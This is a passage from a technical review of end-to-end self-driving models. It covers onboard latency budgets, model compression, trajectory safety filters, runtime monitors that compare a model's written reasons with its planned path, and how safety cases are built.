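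Errors also grow as the model predicts further ahead, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. Zhu and colleagues reduced this by training on chains of the model's own predictions over the full 4 s, which cut the final position error from 6.2 to 4.0 m. Xiaomi builds a 3D model of the scene from real images and uses it to anchor the video. Waymo says that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations.

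*WorldLens* (2025) tests for such errors by letting a planner drive in the generated video until it completes the route, collides or leaves the road. Either the planner or the video can cause a failure. Running the same planner on the same route in a simulator rebuilt from a recording helps to tell which, as long as the planner stays near the recorded path.

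## Meeting the time limit of the car's computer

The speeds reported for FastWorld and AD-E2E-JEPA were measured on desktop and data-centre chips, so they do not show how fast either model would run in a car or how soon the car would brake.

### From camera to brakes

Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 ms per plan, during which a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 1.5 m. The model accounts for only part of the delay. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which describes a model for drones, lists delays that its own timings omit, including camera exposure, sensor transport, controller scheduling and actuator response.

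The table gives an example time budget for a car that reads its cameras ten times a second. Only the model's speed comes from measurements; the other times are assumed. In the slow case, the model writes an 80-token reason instead of a 40-token one, at 1.75 ms per token.

| Stage | Typical (ms) | Slow (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next camera frame | 50 | 100 |
| Exposure and transfer of the image | 30 | 40 |
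| Driving model | 99 | 169 |
| Checks and controller | 20 | 30 |
| Brakes build up force | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 349 | 539 |
| Distance covered at 15 m/s | 5.2 m | 8.1 m |

Braking at 8 m/s² takes another 14 m. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car stops just short of them in the typical case and hits them at about 6 m/s in the slow case.

Published latencies are nearly always means or medians, which can hide rare slow plans. A planner that takes 80 ms on 99 frames and 500 ms on the hundredth averages 84 ms. At ten plans a second, it is late every 10 s, and a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 7.5 m before the late plan arrives. Crowded scenes also tend to need longer reasoning, so delays are likely to be most common where they are most dangerous. The controller can correct a late plan for the car's own movement, but not for a pedestrian who has started walking since the camera took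 the image. Developers should therefore base the time budget on something like the slowest plan in 10,000, which comes up about every 17 minutes, and measure it with all the car's other software running.

### Timings on workstations, desktops and car hardware

DiffusionDrive ran at 45 frames per second on a desktop graphics card. Zheng and colleagues ran Hyper Diffusion Planner at only 10 plans per second, but they did so in a real car, which is stronger evidence that a diffusion model can meet the time limit.

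Larger models are much slower on car hardware. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) sped up Alpamayo 1.5 in *FlashDrive* and timed it on several chips. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) speeds up two other driving models, SimWAM and DriveWAM, on a computer mounted in a vehicle. *Commit2Drive* (2026) presents a VLA whose language model has only 0.5 billion parameters. Arrows in the table show the time before and after each speed-up.

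| Chip | Model | Time per plan (ms) | Distance at 15 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer in Xiaomi's test car | Hyper Diffusion Planner | 100 | 1.5 |
| Jetson AGX Orin in a vehicle | SimWAM | 1,710 → 870 | 26 → 13 |
| Jetson AGX Orin in a vehicle | DriveWAM | 5,105 → 3,733 | 77 → 56 |
| Jetson Thor, an embedded module | Alpamayo 1.5 | 3,770 → 944 | 57 → 14 |
| RTX 4090, desktop | Alpamayo 1.5 | 1,307 → 217 | 20 → 3.3 |
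| RTX 4090, desktop | Commit2Drive | 260 → 217 | 3.9 → 3.3 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation | Alpamayo 1.5 | 717 → 151 | 11 → 2.3 |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation | Alpamayo-R1 | 99 | 1.5 |

NVIDIA drove Alpamayo-R1 on city streets but timed it on the workstation card. On the same type of card, Li and colleagues measured 704 ms for the released version, Alpamayo 1. That version takes more images than NVIDIA's experimental models and is larger than some of them, which probably explains much of the gap. Timings of other models conflict too. *Commit2Drive* measured 251 ms for the VLA ORION on an RTX 4090, but also lists another paper's figure of about 1,106 ms on an A100. Speeds are comparable only if both models ran on the same machine with the same inputs.

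Car chips are slow mainly because of their memory. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates a model's minimum running time as

$$T = \sum_{o} \max\!\left(\frac{\text{operations}_o}{\text{operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes}_o}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right),$$

where $o$ runs over the blocks of the network. The Jetson AGX Thor can do slightly more arithmetic per second than a desktop RTX 5090, but it moves 273 GB of data per second instead of 1,792. The estimate for the rover's model is 108 ms on the desktop card and 340 ms on the Thor.

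Limited memory bandwidth slows language models most, because they read nearly all their weights from memory for every token they generate. A model with 8 billion parameters, about the size of the language model in Alpamayo 1.5, must read 16 GB per token at two bytes per parameter. This takes 9 ms on the desktop card and 59 ms on the Thor. Generating 16 tokens of reasoning therefore takes at least 0.14 s on the desktop card and 0.94 s on the Thor.

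The model also has to share the car's computer with the rest of the driving software. In a real-vehicle test in *Efficient Block-Layer Parallel Inference for Vision-Language-Action on Hybrid Architectures* (2026), ORION did not fit in the GPU's memory alongside that software and ran only after the researchers moved part of its work to the main processor.

### Fewer image tokens

Alpamayo-R1 normally turns each image into 160 tokens, so seven cameras produce 1,120 per moment. NVIDIA also tested a tokeniser that merges all cameras into three perpendicular planes around the car. With a grid of 96 × 96 × 48 cells and patches 8 cells wide, the planes have

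$$12 \times 12 + 12 \times 6 + 12 \times 6 = 288$$

patches, and each becomes one token, however many cameras the car has. Seven cameras then cost about 41 tokens per image, a saving of almost four times. With two cameras the saving almost disappears (288 tokens against 320).

*Alpamayo-R1* reports how using fewer than the original 160 tokens per image changes trajectory error with four cameras. Planes with 45 tokens per image raised the error by 4%, and planes with 104 lowered it by 3%. Flex, which compresses several cameras and moments together, lowered it by 2% with only 8 tokens per image. These are averages, so they could hide errors involving a small object that matters in only a few clips. The half-hidden pedestrian 31 m away, for example, is about 13 pixels wide in a 30° telephoto image 448 pixels across, less than half the width that one of the original tokens covers. With 8 tokens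 per image, each token has to represent what 20 did before.

Li and colleagues save time by processing only the newest images. Alpamayo 1.5 takes images from four moments, three of which were already in the previous input, so their system reuses the stored keys and values for those three. The stored values are slightly out of date, which raised the error of a single trajectory from 1.72 to 2.04 m. Retraining only the action expert, which reads all the stored keys and values, brought the error back to 1.73 m. Retraining the VLM instead raised it to 4.69 m.

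### Fewer passes for the reason and the trajectory

Alpamayo-R1 takes 222 ms to generate a trajectory one token at a time, but its action expert generates the whole trajectory at once in 8.75 ms. This cuts the total time from 312 to 99 ms without reducing quality. In a separate comparison, NVIDIA's flow-matching version drove 1.27 km between at-fault events in AlpaSim, while a model that needed only six trajectory tokens drove 0.59 km.

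The action expert can also skip steps. Li and colleagues found that the velocity in flow matching changes sharply at the start and end of generation and little in between, so they compute it at only four of eight steps and reuse the most recent value at the others. The final steps matter most. In the earlier crate example, reusing the second velocity for the third step still gives a swerve of 2.00 m, because the last step corrects the sample. Reusing the third velocity for the last step gives a swerve of 1.81 m.

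*Trailblazer-F* drafts the denoising steps with little computation and verifies them with the full network, accepting about seven in ten on average. The resulting trajectories stay close to the original ones in the on-vehicle scenes it shows.

Li and colleagues trained a small network that proposes eight tokens of the written reason at once. The large model checks the block in one pass and accepts 5.6 tokens on average, so a typical 16-token reason takes about three rounds and 58 ms instead of 171 ms. This works because most driving explanations are predictable. If the small network predicted poorly in an unusual scene and each round yielded only one token, the reason would take more than 300 ms, longer than if the large model worked alone.

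The table shows each change on its own, then all of them together. The errors are average distances from the human path over 6.4 s.

| Alpamayo 1.5 on the workstation card | Time (ms) | Error of one trajectory (m) | Best of six (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 717 | 1.705 | 0.767 |
| Better-compiled software | 513 | 1.673 | 0.770 |
| + stored frames | 356 | 1.697 | 0.791 |
| + drafted reason | 401 | 1.633 | 0.777 |
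| + skipped steps | 450 | 1.536 | 0.812 |
| + all three | 176 | 1.563 | 0.850 |
| + all three and lower precision | 151 | 1.573 | 0.844 |

The single trajectory improved by 8%, while the best of six got 10% worse. This would happen if the six trajectories had become more alike. Similar trajectories do little harm in ordinary traffic, but in a rare scene the right manoeuvre may be one that the model generates only occasionally.

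In AlpaSim, the faster model left the road in 32% of 100 scenes, down from 41%, and collided in 15%, down from 19%, but it drove facing the wrong way in 51%, up from 45%. With only 100 scenes, these small differences could all be due to chance. The simulator also appears to wait for each plan, since one simulated step took 1,150 ms of computing before the changes. If so, these scores don't reflect the harm that a late plan does on the road.

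### Lower precision and pruning

Lower-precision arithmetic stores each number with fewer bits. Li and colleagues store the VLM's weights in 4 bits and do its arithmetic in 8, but keep the action expert at 16 because rounding errors there would directly affect the trajectory. Memory use falls from 31.6 to 18.3 GB, and the table shows almost no change in error. On a chip with slow memory, 4-bit weights should help more, since the chip then reads a quarter as much data for each token.

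Pruning removes parts of the network. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) removed attention heads and the channels of the layers between them from Alpamayo 1.5. It estimated each part's importance by how much removing it would change the loss, separately for the written reason and the trajectory. The two rankings agree in the early layers but diverge in the later ones, so a part that matters little for the trajectory can be essential for the reason. The method therefore keeps any part that ranks high on either list.

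The table compares it with pruning by the trajectory loss alone and with two general methods, LLM-Pruner and Týr-the-Pruner. On LingoQA, a model that always answered "yes" would score 37.6.

| Alpamayo 1.5 | Parameters removed | Error, ordinary clips (m) | Error, rare events (m) | AlpaSim score | LingoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.842 | 0.928 | 0.750 | 73.2 |
| Both rankings | 24% | 0.950 | 1.038 | 0.828 | 68.8 |
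| Trajectory ranking only | 24% | 1.008 | 1.184 | 0.783 | 37.0 |
| Týr-the-Pruner | 24% | 0.950 | 1.178 | 0.786 | 34.2 |
| LLM-Pruner | 24% | 1.451 | 1.597 | 0.811 | 44.8 |

Every pruned model in the table has a higher AlpaSim score than the original, including three whose answers about the scene are little better than always saying "yes". The AlpaSim score also does not account for traffic lights. Kim and colleagues show one scene in which a light turns from green to amber to red. The original model stops at the line, the Týr-the-Pruner version crosses on amber at 15 m/s, and the LLM-Pruner version stops 6.8 m past the line.

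The open-loop average can also miss damage from compression. Týr-the-Pruner and the method with both rankings have the same error on ordinary clips, but their errors differ by 14 cm on 1,271 clips of rare events. The original model may have been trained on some of those clips. If one clip in 100 is rare and its error doubles from 1 to 2 m, the average rises by only 1 cm, which is small compared with the 95% interval for the original model's average (0.77 to 0.92 m). Developers should therefore compare the original and compressed models on the same rare clips, one kind of event at a time, and count red-light violations separately.

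Kim and colleagues also removed 94% of the channels in the action expert, which brought the total reduction to 39% and changed the open-loop error by about a millimetre. Time per plan fell from 1,342 to 978 ms, and peak memory fell by 37%. The speed-up of 1.37 times is smaller than FlashDrive's 4.7, but the two methods could be combined because pruning shrinks the model itself.

### Reasoning only when the scene calls for it

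Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 ms per plan, but would take 29 ms if it didn't write out its reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* proposes reasoning only when needed as future work, and cites AdaThinkDrive, which learned when to reason through reinforcement learning. *Commit2Drive* instead uses rules to decide when to reason, which saves 43 ms per step.

Reasoning only on difficult frames lowers the average time much more than the worst-case time. If the model reasons on one frame in five, its average falls to 43 ms, but the frames with reasoning still take 99 ms. The car therefore needs the same hardware unless the reasoning runs in the background while a fast planner keeps driving. The trigger can also fail, because a rule that detects pedestrians will not fire for a mattress. NVIDIA measured a higher off-road rate in AlpaSim without reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much worse the car might drive if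 the trigger never fired.

Car hardware also limits how quickly these models can respond. *ParkSense* (2026) cites 15 to 25 tokens per second for 4-bit, 7-billion-parameter text models on a Jetson AGX Orin, plus 2 to 4 s to process an image. A 40-token explanation would therefore take 4 to 7 s, which is fast enough for choosing a parking place but not for reacting to a pedestrian.

### A small model trained by a large one

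At 16-bit precision, Alpamayo 2 Super's 32-billion-parameter VLM would take at least 0.23 s to generate each token on a chip with 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a large one's outputs. According to NVIDIA, the compact models that developers distil from Alpamayo run on the company's in-car computer, DRIVE AGX Thor.

The size of the compact model is less certain. According to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), an account of an industry summit in the Japanese business magazine 日経ビジネス電子版, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun put it at about 2 billion parameters after the 34-billion-parameter model was distilled and converted to lower precision. NVIDIA's pages on Alpamayo 2 Super confirm the distillation but not that number. The closest published model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2.65 billion parameters. In 4-bit form, reading its weights from memory would take about 5 ms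 per token on the same chip.

Kim and colleagues measured Edge's error at 0.916 m on ordinary clips, against 0.842 m for Alpamayo 1.5, a model four times as large. On 262 clips of rare events, Edge's error was 0.964 m and Alpamayo 1.5's was 1.000 m, a difference well within the uncertainty. A small model can therefore come close to a much larger one in open-loop tests, but removing parameters harms it more. Removing 24% of the parameters raised the error on ordinary clips by 31% for Edge and 13% for Alpamayo 1.5.

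## Checking each planned trajectory before it is driven

A planner that runs fast enough on the car's computer can still output a trajectory that would hit someone. Developers therefore check trajectories before the car drives them. They can score several sampled trajectories and keep the best, force a trajectory to obey hard limits, test its distance to other vehicles, and let an independent system replace it.

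### Why likely trajectories need a check

A diffusion planner starts from random noise, so a safe trajectory in one test does not guarantee a safe one the next time. Fixing the noise helps little on the road because every camera frame is new.

Training makes a planner more likely to produce trajectories that are common in the recordings, whether or not they are safe. If one recorded driver in 100 passed a half-hidden pedestrian without slowing down, a perfectly trained planner does the same in one sample out of 100. Nearly all of those drivers hit no one, so the recordings don't show that it was dangerous.

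Training also puts no hard limits on the trajectories a model can produce, and guidance makes collisions rarer without ruling them out. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues say a developer must demonstrate a failure rate of about one per 10 million to 100 million hours of driving. A planner that produces ten plans per second would make 360 billion plans in 10 million hours.

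### Scoring several samples

A planner can generate many trajectories and pick the best, as DiffusionDriveV2 does. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Drive*, add information about feasibility and risk to this choice:

1. A network proposes 64 starting trajectories, centred on where the car would go at its current speed and acceleration.
2. The planner marks the places that are drivable, according to its BEV features, and that the car can reach within limits on steering and acceleration. It moves the first three waypoints of each starting trajectory into this area.
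3. A diffusion decoder turns the starting trajectories into 64 candidates in one denoising step, and a small network adjusts each waypoint by up to 1 m in each direction.
4. The planner computes a risk map. At each position $P$, the risk is

$$R(P) = \lambda_{\text{off}}\,\big(1-p_{\text{drv}}(P)\big) + \lambda_{\text{obs}}\,p_{\text{obs}}(P),$$

where $p_{\text{drv}}$ is the probability that the position is drivable, $p_{\text{obs}}$ the probability that something occupies it, and the two $\lambda$ are weights.

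5. A scoring network looks up the scene features along each candidate, with extra attention to risky positions, and the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

A trajectory that clears the parked van by 0.3 m has almost the same shape as one that clears it by 1 m. The risk map helps the scorer tell them apart.

FIRE-Drive reaches a PDMS of 91.5. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues trained several scorers on the same candidate trajectories. The full scorer reached 91.0, and the one without risk information for each candidate reached 90.3. Two training runs of the same planner can differ by at least that much. On Bench2Drive, FIRE-Drive has a Driving Score of 71.4, well below the 87 of DiffRefiner and UniTeD.

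FIRE-Drive's collision subscore is 98.9 out of 100. A scene loses half or all of its points for a collision, so FIRE-Drive causes a collision in 1.1% to 2.2% of navtest scenes. Scoring can only select from the candidates it receives. All 64 candidates come from the same scene features, so if a pedestrian is missing from those features, every candidate is generated without information about that pedestrian. If each candidate instead had an independent 1% chance of hitting the pedestrian, it would be practically impossible for all 64 to do so.

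### Hard limits on speed and path

A control barrier function turns a safety requirement into a limit on the car's controls. Let $h(\mathbf x)$ be a margin that is positive when the car's state $\mathbf x$ is safe, such as the distance to an obstacle minus 2 m. The car moves according to $\dot{\mathbf x} = f(\mathbf x) + g(\mathbf x)\,u$, where $u$ contains steering and acceleration. The controls must satisfy

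$$\nabla h(\mathbf x)^\top\big(f(\mathbf x)+g(\mathbf x)\,u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\big(h(\mathbf x)\big).$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function $\alpha$ rises with $h$ and is zero at $h=0$, so the margin is allowed to shrink quickly while it is large but not to shrink at all once it reaches zero. Of the controls that satisfy the inequality, a safety filter picks the ones closest to the planner's.

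Suppose the street has only one lane, so the ego vehicle cannot pass the van. On a straight approach at speed $v$, the margin shrinks at rate $v$. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, the inequality becomes $v \le 0.5h$.

| Distance to the van (m) | Margin $h$ (m) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Plan to continue at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 11.5 | Unchanged |
| 18 | 16 | 8.0 | At the limit |
| 10 | 8 | 4.0 | Slowed to 4 m/s |
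| 4 | 2 | 1.0 | Slowed to 1 m/s |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Stopped |

Braking starts at 4 m/s² and becomes gentler, which a car can easily do. With $\alpha(h) = 1.5h$, the limit takes effect only 7.3 m from the van and requires braking at 12 m/s², more than tyres can deliver on a dry road. The car therefore cannot make the stop that the inequality guarantees.

*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) builds this kind of filter into Diffusion Planner. The filter keeps the planned path and changes only the speed, because a filter that also steers can push the car into the oncoming lane. Like guidance, it corrects the clean guess in every denoising step.

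Ku and Lyu tested the filter on the 68 Val14 scenes in which Diffusion Planner had collided. The collision rate was 10% with the filter, compared with 74% for guidance and 79% for an optimiser that could also steer. Applying the filter only once, after denoising, gave 17%. On all of Val14 the nuPlan score rose from 83 to 88, so the filter was not preventing collisions by stopping the car everywhere. Filtering once makes planning 1.5 times slower, and filtering at every denoising step makes it five times slower, at two plans per second.

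The formal guarantee is narrower than these results suggest. The proof assumes that the ego vehicle can choose its speed freely, and so can always stop instantly. The paper's derivative also includes only the ego vehicle's own motion, so an oncoming car can use up the margin even if the ego vehicle satisfies the inequality.

*BridgeGuard* instead changes the path and leaves the speed alone, for planners that output the two separately. Its network, DistanceFieldNet, learns to predict from the planner's own BEV features how far any position lies inside an obstacle at each future moment. During denoising, the gradient of this distance is used to push the path out of obstacles, more strongly in the late steps. The network is trained on positions along many typical trajectories, because positions on the path the human drove are nearly always safe and would teach it little about danger.

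BridgeGuard raised the Driving Score on Bench2Drive from 80.8 to 90.5 for a version of DiffusionDrive. For the stronger BridgeDrive, the score rose from 88.0 to 90.9, a gain smaller than the usual variation between runs. BridgeGuard's safety proof assumes an exact field and infinitely small steps, which the working system only approximates. BridgeGuard also cannot change the target speed, so it would not help on the one-lane street, where the only safe action is to brake.

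Other filters rely on a prepared backup manoeuvre, such as stopping in the lane. They let the car follow the planner for one more step only if the backup would still be safe afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three of these methods. Ku and Lyu object that the usual backup, emergency braking, can be dangerous in dense traffic.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A margin that includes braking distance avoids demanding impossible stops. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, defines such a margin for following another vehicle. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, must stay at least

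$$d_{\min} = \left[\,v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\,\right]_+$$

behind a front car at speed $v_f$, where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The formula assumes the worst case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_{\max}$. The rear car keeps accelerating at $a$ for its response time $\rho$, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, the least it promises to apply.

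For two cars at 15 m/s, with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 4$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s², the required distance is

$$7.5 + 0.25 + 32 - 14.1 = 25.7\ \text{m}.$$

The required distance grows with computing delay. It is 22 m at the typical delay of 0.35 s from the earlier time budget and almost 27 m in the slow case of 0.54 s. Raising the ego vehicle's assumed braking from 4 to 8 m/s² has a much larger effect, reducing the required distance at $\rho = 0.5$ s to 9.7 m.

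Engineers can inspect the RSS rule, and each plan clearly passes or fails it. RSS aims to ensure that the ego vehicle does not cause a collision, but a car that obeys it can still be hit by a driver who does not. The rule can also make the car too cautious. In the earlier merge example, cars travel at 8 m/s with 10 m between them, and RSS with these values requires 10.4 m on each side of the ego vehicle. Applied strictly, the rule rejects every merge and brings back the frozen robot problem.

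### Arbitration at NVIDIA and validation at Waymo

Some developers run a second driving system to supply another trajectory when a check rejects the first. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes the driver-assistance software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end network that drives, running in parallel with a classical safety stack that provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its Halos operating system as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking. Halos also isolates safety-critical software so that a fault elsewhere cannot reach the car's controls.

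At the September 2026 summit that 日経ビジネス電子版 covered, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described a more equal arrangement, in which a classical stack and a reasoning stack each generate a trajectory and an arbitration layer evaluates both in real time and selects one. Neither description covers how the system compares the trajectories or how often it selects the classical one. Kani cites the CLA's top safety rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, but that rating covers crash protection and functions such as emergency braking, so it does not test arbitration.

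Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a foundation model with two encoders. A fast one merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned features. A slower VLM, trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle is burning beside a clear lane, even though driving on would pass a check based only on distances. A decoder then uses the output of both encoders to predict other road users' behaviour, draw a map and generate the ego vehicle's trajectory.

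Waymo trains the parts of its driving system together, as in end-to-end driving, but keeps explicit objects and road elements alongside the learned features. An onboard layer uses these objects and road elements to verify the generated trajectories. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as an independent, AI-based system that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks those that fail. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says the extra work is justified because even the best models hallucinate and a car cannot undo a mistake.

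The layer seems to be only partly independent, because in the 2025 account the decoder that generates the trajectories also outputs signals for validating them. Waymo does not report how often the layer blocks a trajectory or how often it does so wrongly. The company's crash record covers the whole system, so it cannot show what this layer contributes.

### Shared blind spots

All the learned checks above depend on the planner's perception of the scene. FIRE-Drive computes its risk map from predicted road and obstacle positions, BridgeGuard reads the planner's BEV features, and PC-Diffuser uses the planner's motion forecasts to select which vehicles to avoid. If the network misses a pedestrian behind a van, each of them approves a trajectory through the pedestrian. PC-Diffuser's results do not reveal this weakness because nuPlan supplied the true object positions.

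A separate perception system removes much of the overlap but brings back the hand-built software that end-to-end driving was meant to replace, including its detection thresholds. With a high threshold, the system again discards the half-hidden pedestrian, and with a low one, the car brakes for shadows.

Suppose the planner misses one hazard in 10,000 and the checker misses one in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss the same hazard once in a million. If a tenth of the planner's misses have causes that also blind the checker, such as low sun shining into a camera they share, both fail about 11 times in a million. Cutting the checker's other misses tenfold would lower this only to about 10. Reducing the shared causes, for instance by having the checker work from lidar or radar, helps much more.

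A checker also cannot detect faults that its rules leave out. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated planners that drove safely but skipped a required checkpoint or reached it late. A monitor that predicted only driving safety detected none of these faults.

### False alarms and missed hazards

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) compared several monitors on the same trajectories. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim and labelled 100 of its trajectories by hand, 9 as unsafe and 91 as safe. They then added 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes.

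SelfOracle detects unfamiliar scenes. It learns to compress and rebuild ordinary camera images, and raises an alarm when it rebuilds a new one badly. The two-second rule raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach within 2 s. The last three monitors compare the trajectory with the model's written reason.

| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories detected (of 9) | False alarms (of 91) | Detected in hazardous scenes (of 15) |
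|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, simple version | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| SelfOracle, variational version | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 | 4 |
| Written reason, fixed rules | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| Written reason, judged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | 7 |
| Written reason, judged by Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 10 |

No monitor is nearly accurate enough to control the brakes alone. Opus 5.5 raised a false alarm on 20% of the safe trajectories. At ten plans per second, that would average about two false alarms a second, though they would come in bursts because successive plans are similar. Yu and colleagues call the two-second rule and SelfOracle simple reference points, and stronger monitors of these kinds may do better. The test had only 9 unsafe trajectories, so detecting 7 of them is consistent with a true detection rate of 40% to 97%.

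Requiring two alarms in a row can reduce false alarms. For the smallest language model that Yu and colleagues tested as a judge, this raised the share of justified alarms from 58% to 88%, but it lowered the share of mismatches between reason and trajectory that the monitor caught from 88% to 60%. Waiting for each extra plan also delays the alarm by 0.1 s.

An alarm can also go off more often in use than in development. In *RESCUE* (2026), which tests monitors for robot arms, developers set an alarm to go off in 5% of successful runs, but it went off in 26.5%. The chance to recover can also pass before an alarm goes off. For one robot policy, an alarm at a random moment came too late in about 73% of the failures that were recoverable at some point. A car may have even less time, because a pedestrian can step into the road within a second.

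### Uncertainty and unfamiliar scenes

A planner can estimate its uncertainty by generating several trajectories and measuring how much they differ. In *RESCUE*, such a monitor had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3% for one robot policy. In driving, however, safe trajectories can also differ, as when some samples pass the crate in the middle of the street on the left and others on the right. If a planner produces only one mode, its samples are similar even when they are wrong. The spread among samples that make the same manoeuvre is more informative, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian that all of them fail to account for. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses this kind of estimate to control how strictly a filter intervenes.

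Detectors of unfamiliar scenes work on the images instead, and an unfamiliar scene need not be dangerous. For example, a bus with a bright new advertisement looks strange but is harmless. Danger can also arise in a familiar scene, such as when a child is behind a parked car on an ordinary street. Yu and colleagues set SelfOracle's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of ordinary frames, but the simple version flagged 18% of the safe trajectories. AlpaSim's rendering errors away from the recorded path may have caused some of these alarms. NVIDIA's safety report describes research that uses predictions of how a scene will develop to decide which anomalies require fail-safe behaviour and which the car can ignore.

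### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a bound with a known probability. Suppose a developer has 999 recorded cases in which a network predicted where another car would be in 3 s. The developer sorts the prediction errors by size and takes the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil ,$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $\delta$ the accepted failure rate. For $\delta = 0.01$, this is the 990th smallest error, say 1.8 m. The next error will then be at most 1.8 m with a probability of at least 99%, however poor the network is. A planner can therefore keep 1.8 m of extra distance. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) combines the method with barrier functions to choose among trajectories.

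The guarantee holds only if the new case comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Suppose the car moves to a city where a tenth of the situations are of a new kind, in which the error exceeds 1.8 m one time in five. The failure rate is then

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%,$$

nearly three times the promised rate, and nothing in the calculation warns of it. The car's own driving can cause a similar shift. If it merges where human drivers waited, the other drivers' reactions differ from those in the recordings.

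*When Environments Shift* (2026) describes the guarantees as collapsing after such a shift and proposes a partial remedy. A diffusion model learns how traffic changes with a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. The system measures this quantity while driving, generates matching synthetic data and recalculates the bound. The method worked in a simulator, but helps only with changes that the developers anticipated and the car can measure.

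Even without a shift, the 99% is an average over all cases, so the bound can hold almost always in ordinary traffic and fail often in rare scenes. Very small failure rates also require a lot of data, because the position $k$ must not exceed $n$. A bound that fails once in 10 million cases requires almost 10 million recorded cases.

### Written reasons as an alarm

When a VLA outputs a reason with each trajectory, another possible check is to compare the two. This can work only if the reason is sound. Yu and colleagues examined 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 and rejected 50. Of those, 43 cited something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reasons for following another vehicle were sound in 40 of 52 cases, but reasons for changing lanes were sound in only 16 of 42.

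In 26 of the 100 cases where the reason was sound, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched their reason. A mismatch is therefore a warning sign, though most mismatches are harmless.

Positions relative to the lane help a model detect when a trajectory doesn't match its stated reason. In one scene, the reason was to move left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.6 m to the right because the road curved that way. Relative to the lane centre, the car had moved left, from 1.0 m right of it to 0.5 m left. All four judging models improved when given lane positions. The best, Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 mismatches with 4 false reports, whereas without lane positions it caught 18 with 15 false reports. The lane positions come from a detailed map, which not every end-to-end car has.

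The choice of judge is limited by how quickly it can check a trajectory before the car drives it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 s per check, during which a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 56 m. Jev 1.14, which outputs only probabilities, took 0.1 s but raised twice as many false alarms as Opus 5.5. Fixed rules took 2 ms but detected only 2 of the 9 unsafe trajectories.

Two weaknesses would remain even with a perfect judge. First, people removed the 50 cases with unsound reasons before the test, which nobody can do in a moving car, and those cases contained 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories. Second, the model's reason and trajectory can share the same mistake. If the model overlooks the pedestrian, its reason may be to keep the lane because the road is clear, and its trajectory will match.

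There is some evidence that a model's written reasons can affect its driving. Yu and colleagues cite VLADriveBench, in which researchers intervened on the reasons and found that they shaped Alpamayo 1.5's actions but not those of ORION, another VLA. A mismatch between reasons and trajectory is therefore weaker evidence of how a model like ORION chose its trajectory.

The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. In Yu and colleagues' test, 77% to 88% of the alarms at the strictest setting were correct, but they caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. That setting suits a disruptive response, such as handing over to the backup system. The loosest setting caught at least 88% of the mismatches, but most of its alarms were false, which is acceptable for marking plans for an engineer to review later. All of these monitors ran on recorded trajectories, so it is still unknown whether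 acting on their alarms would prevent collisions.

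## Showing that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads

The best monitors that Yu and colleagues tested missed two of nine unsafe trajectories, so onboard checks alone cannot justify operating a car without a human driver. The developer has to show that the planner, its checks, the hardware and the fleet's support staff are together safe enough. It does this with a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence backs each claim.

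### What a safety case has to argue

Waymo's safety case makes one top-level claim, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Because this claim allows for some crashes, Waymo has to state which risks it accepts. It breaks down the possible hazards and sets acceptance criteria. Before each release, it gathers evidence on the vehicle's design, driving and operation.

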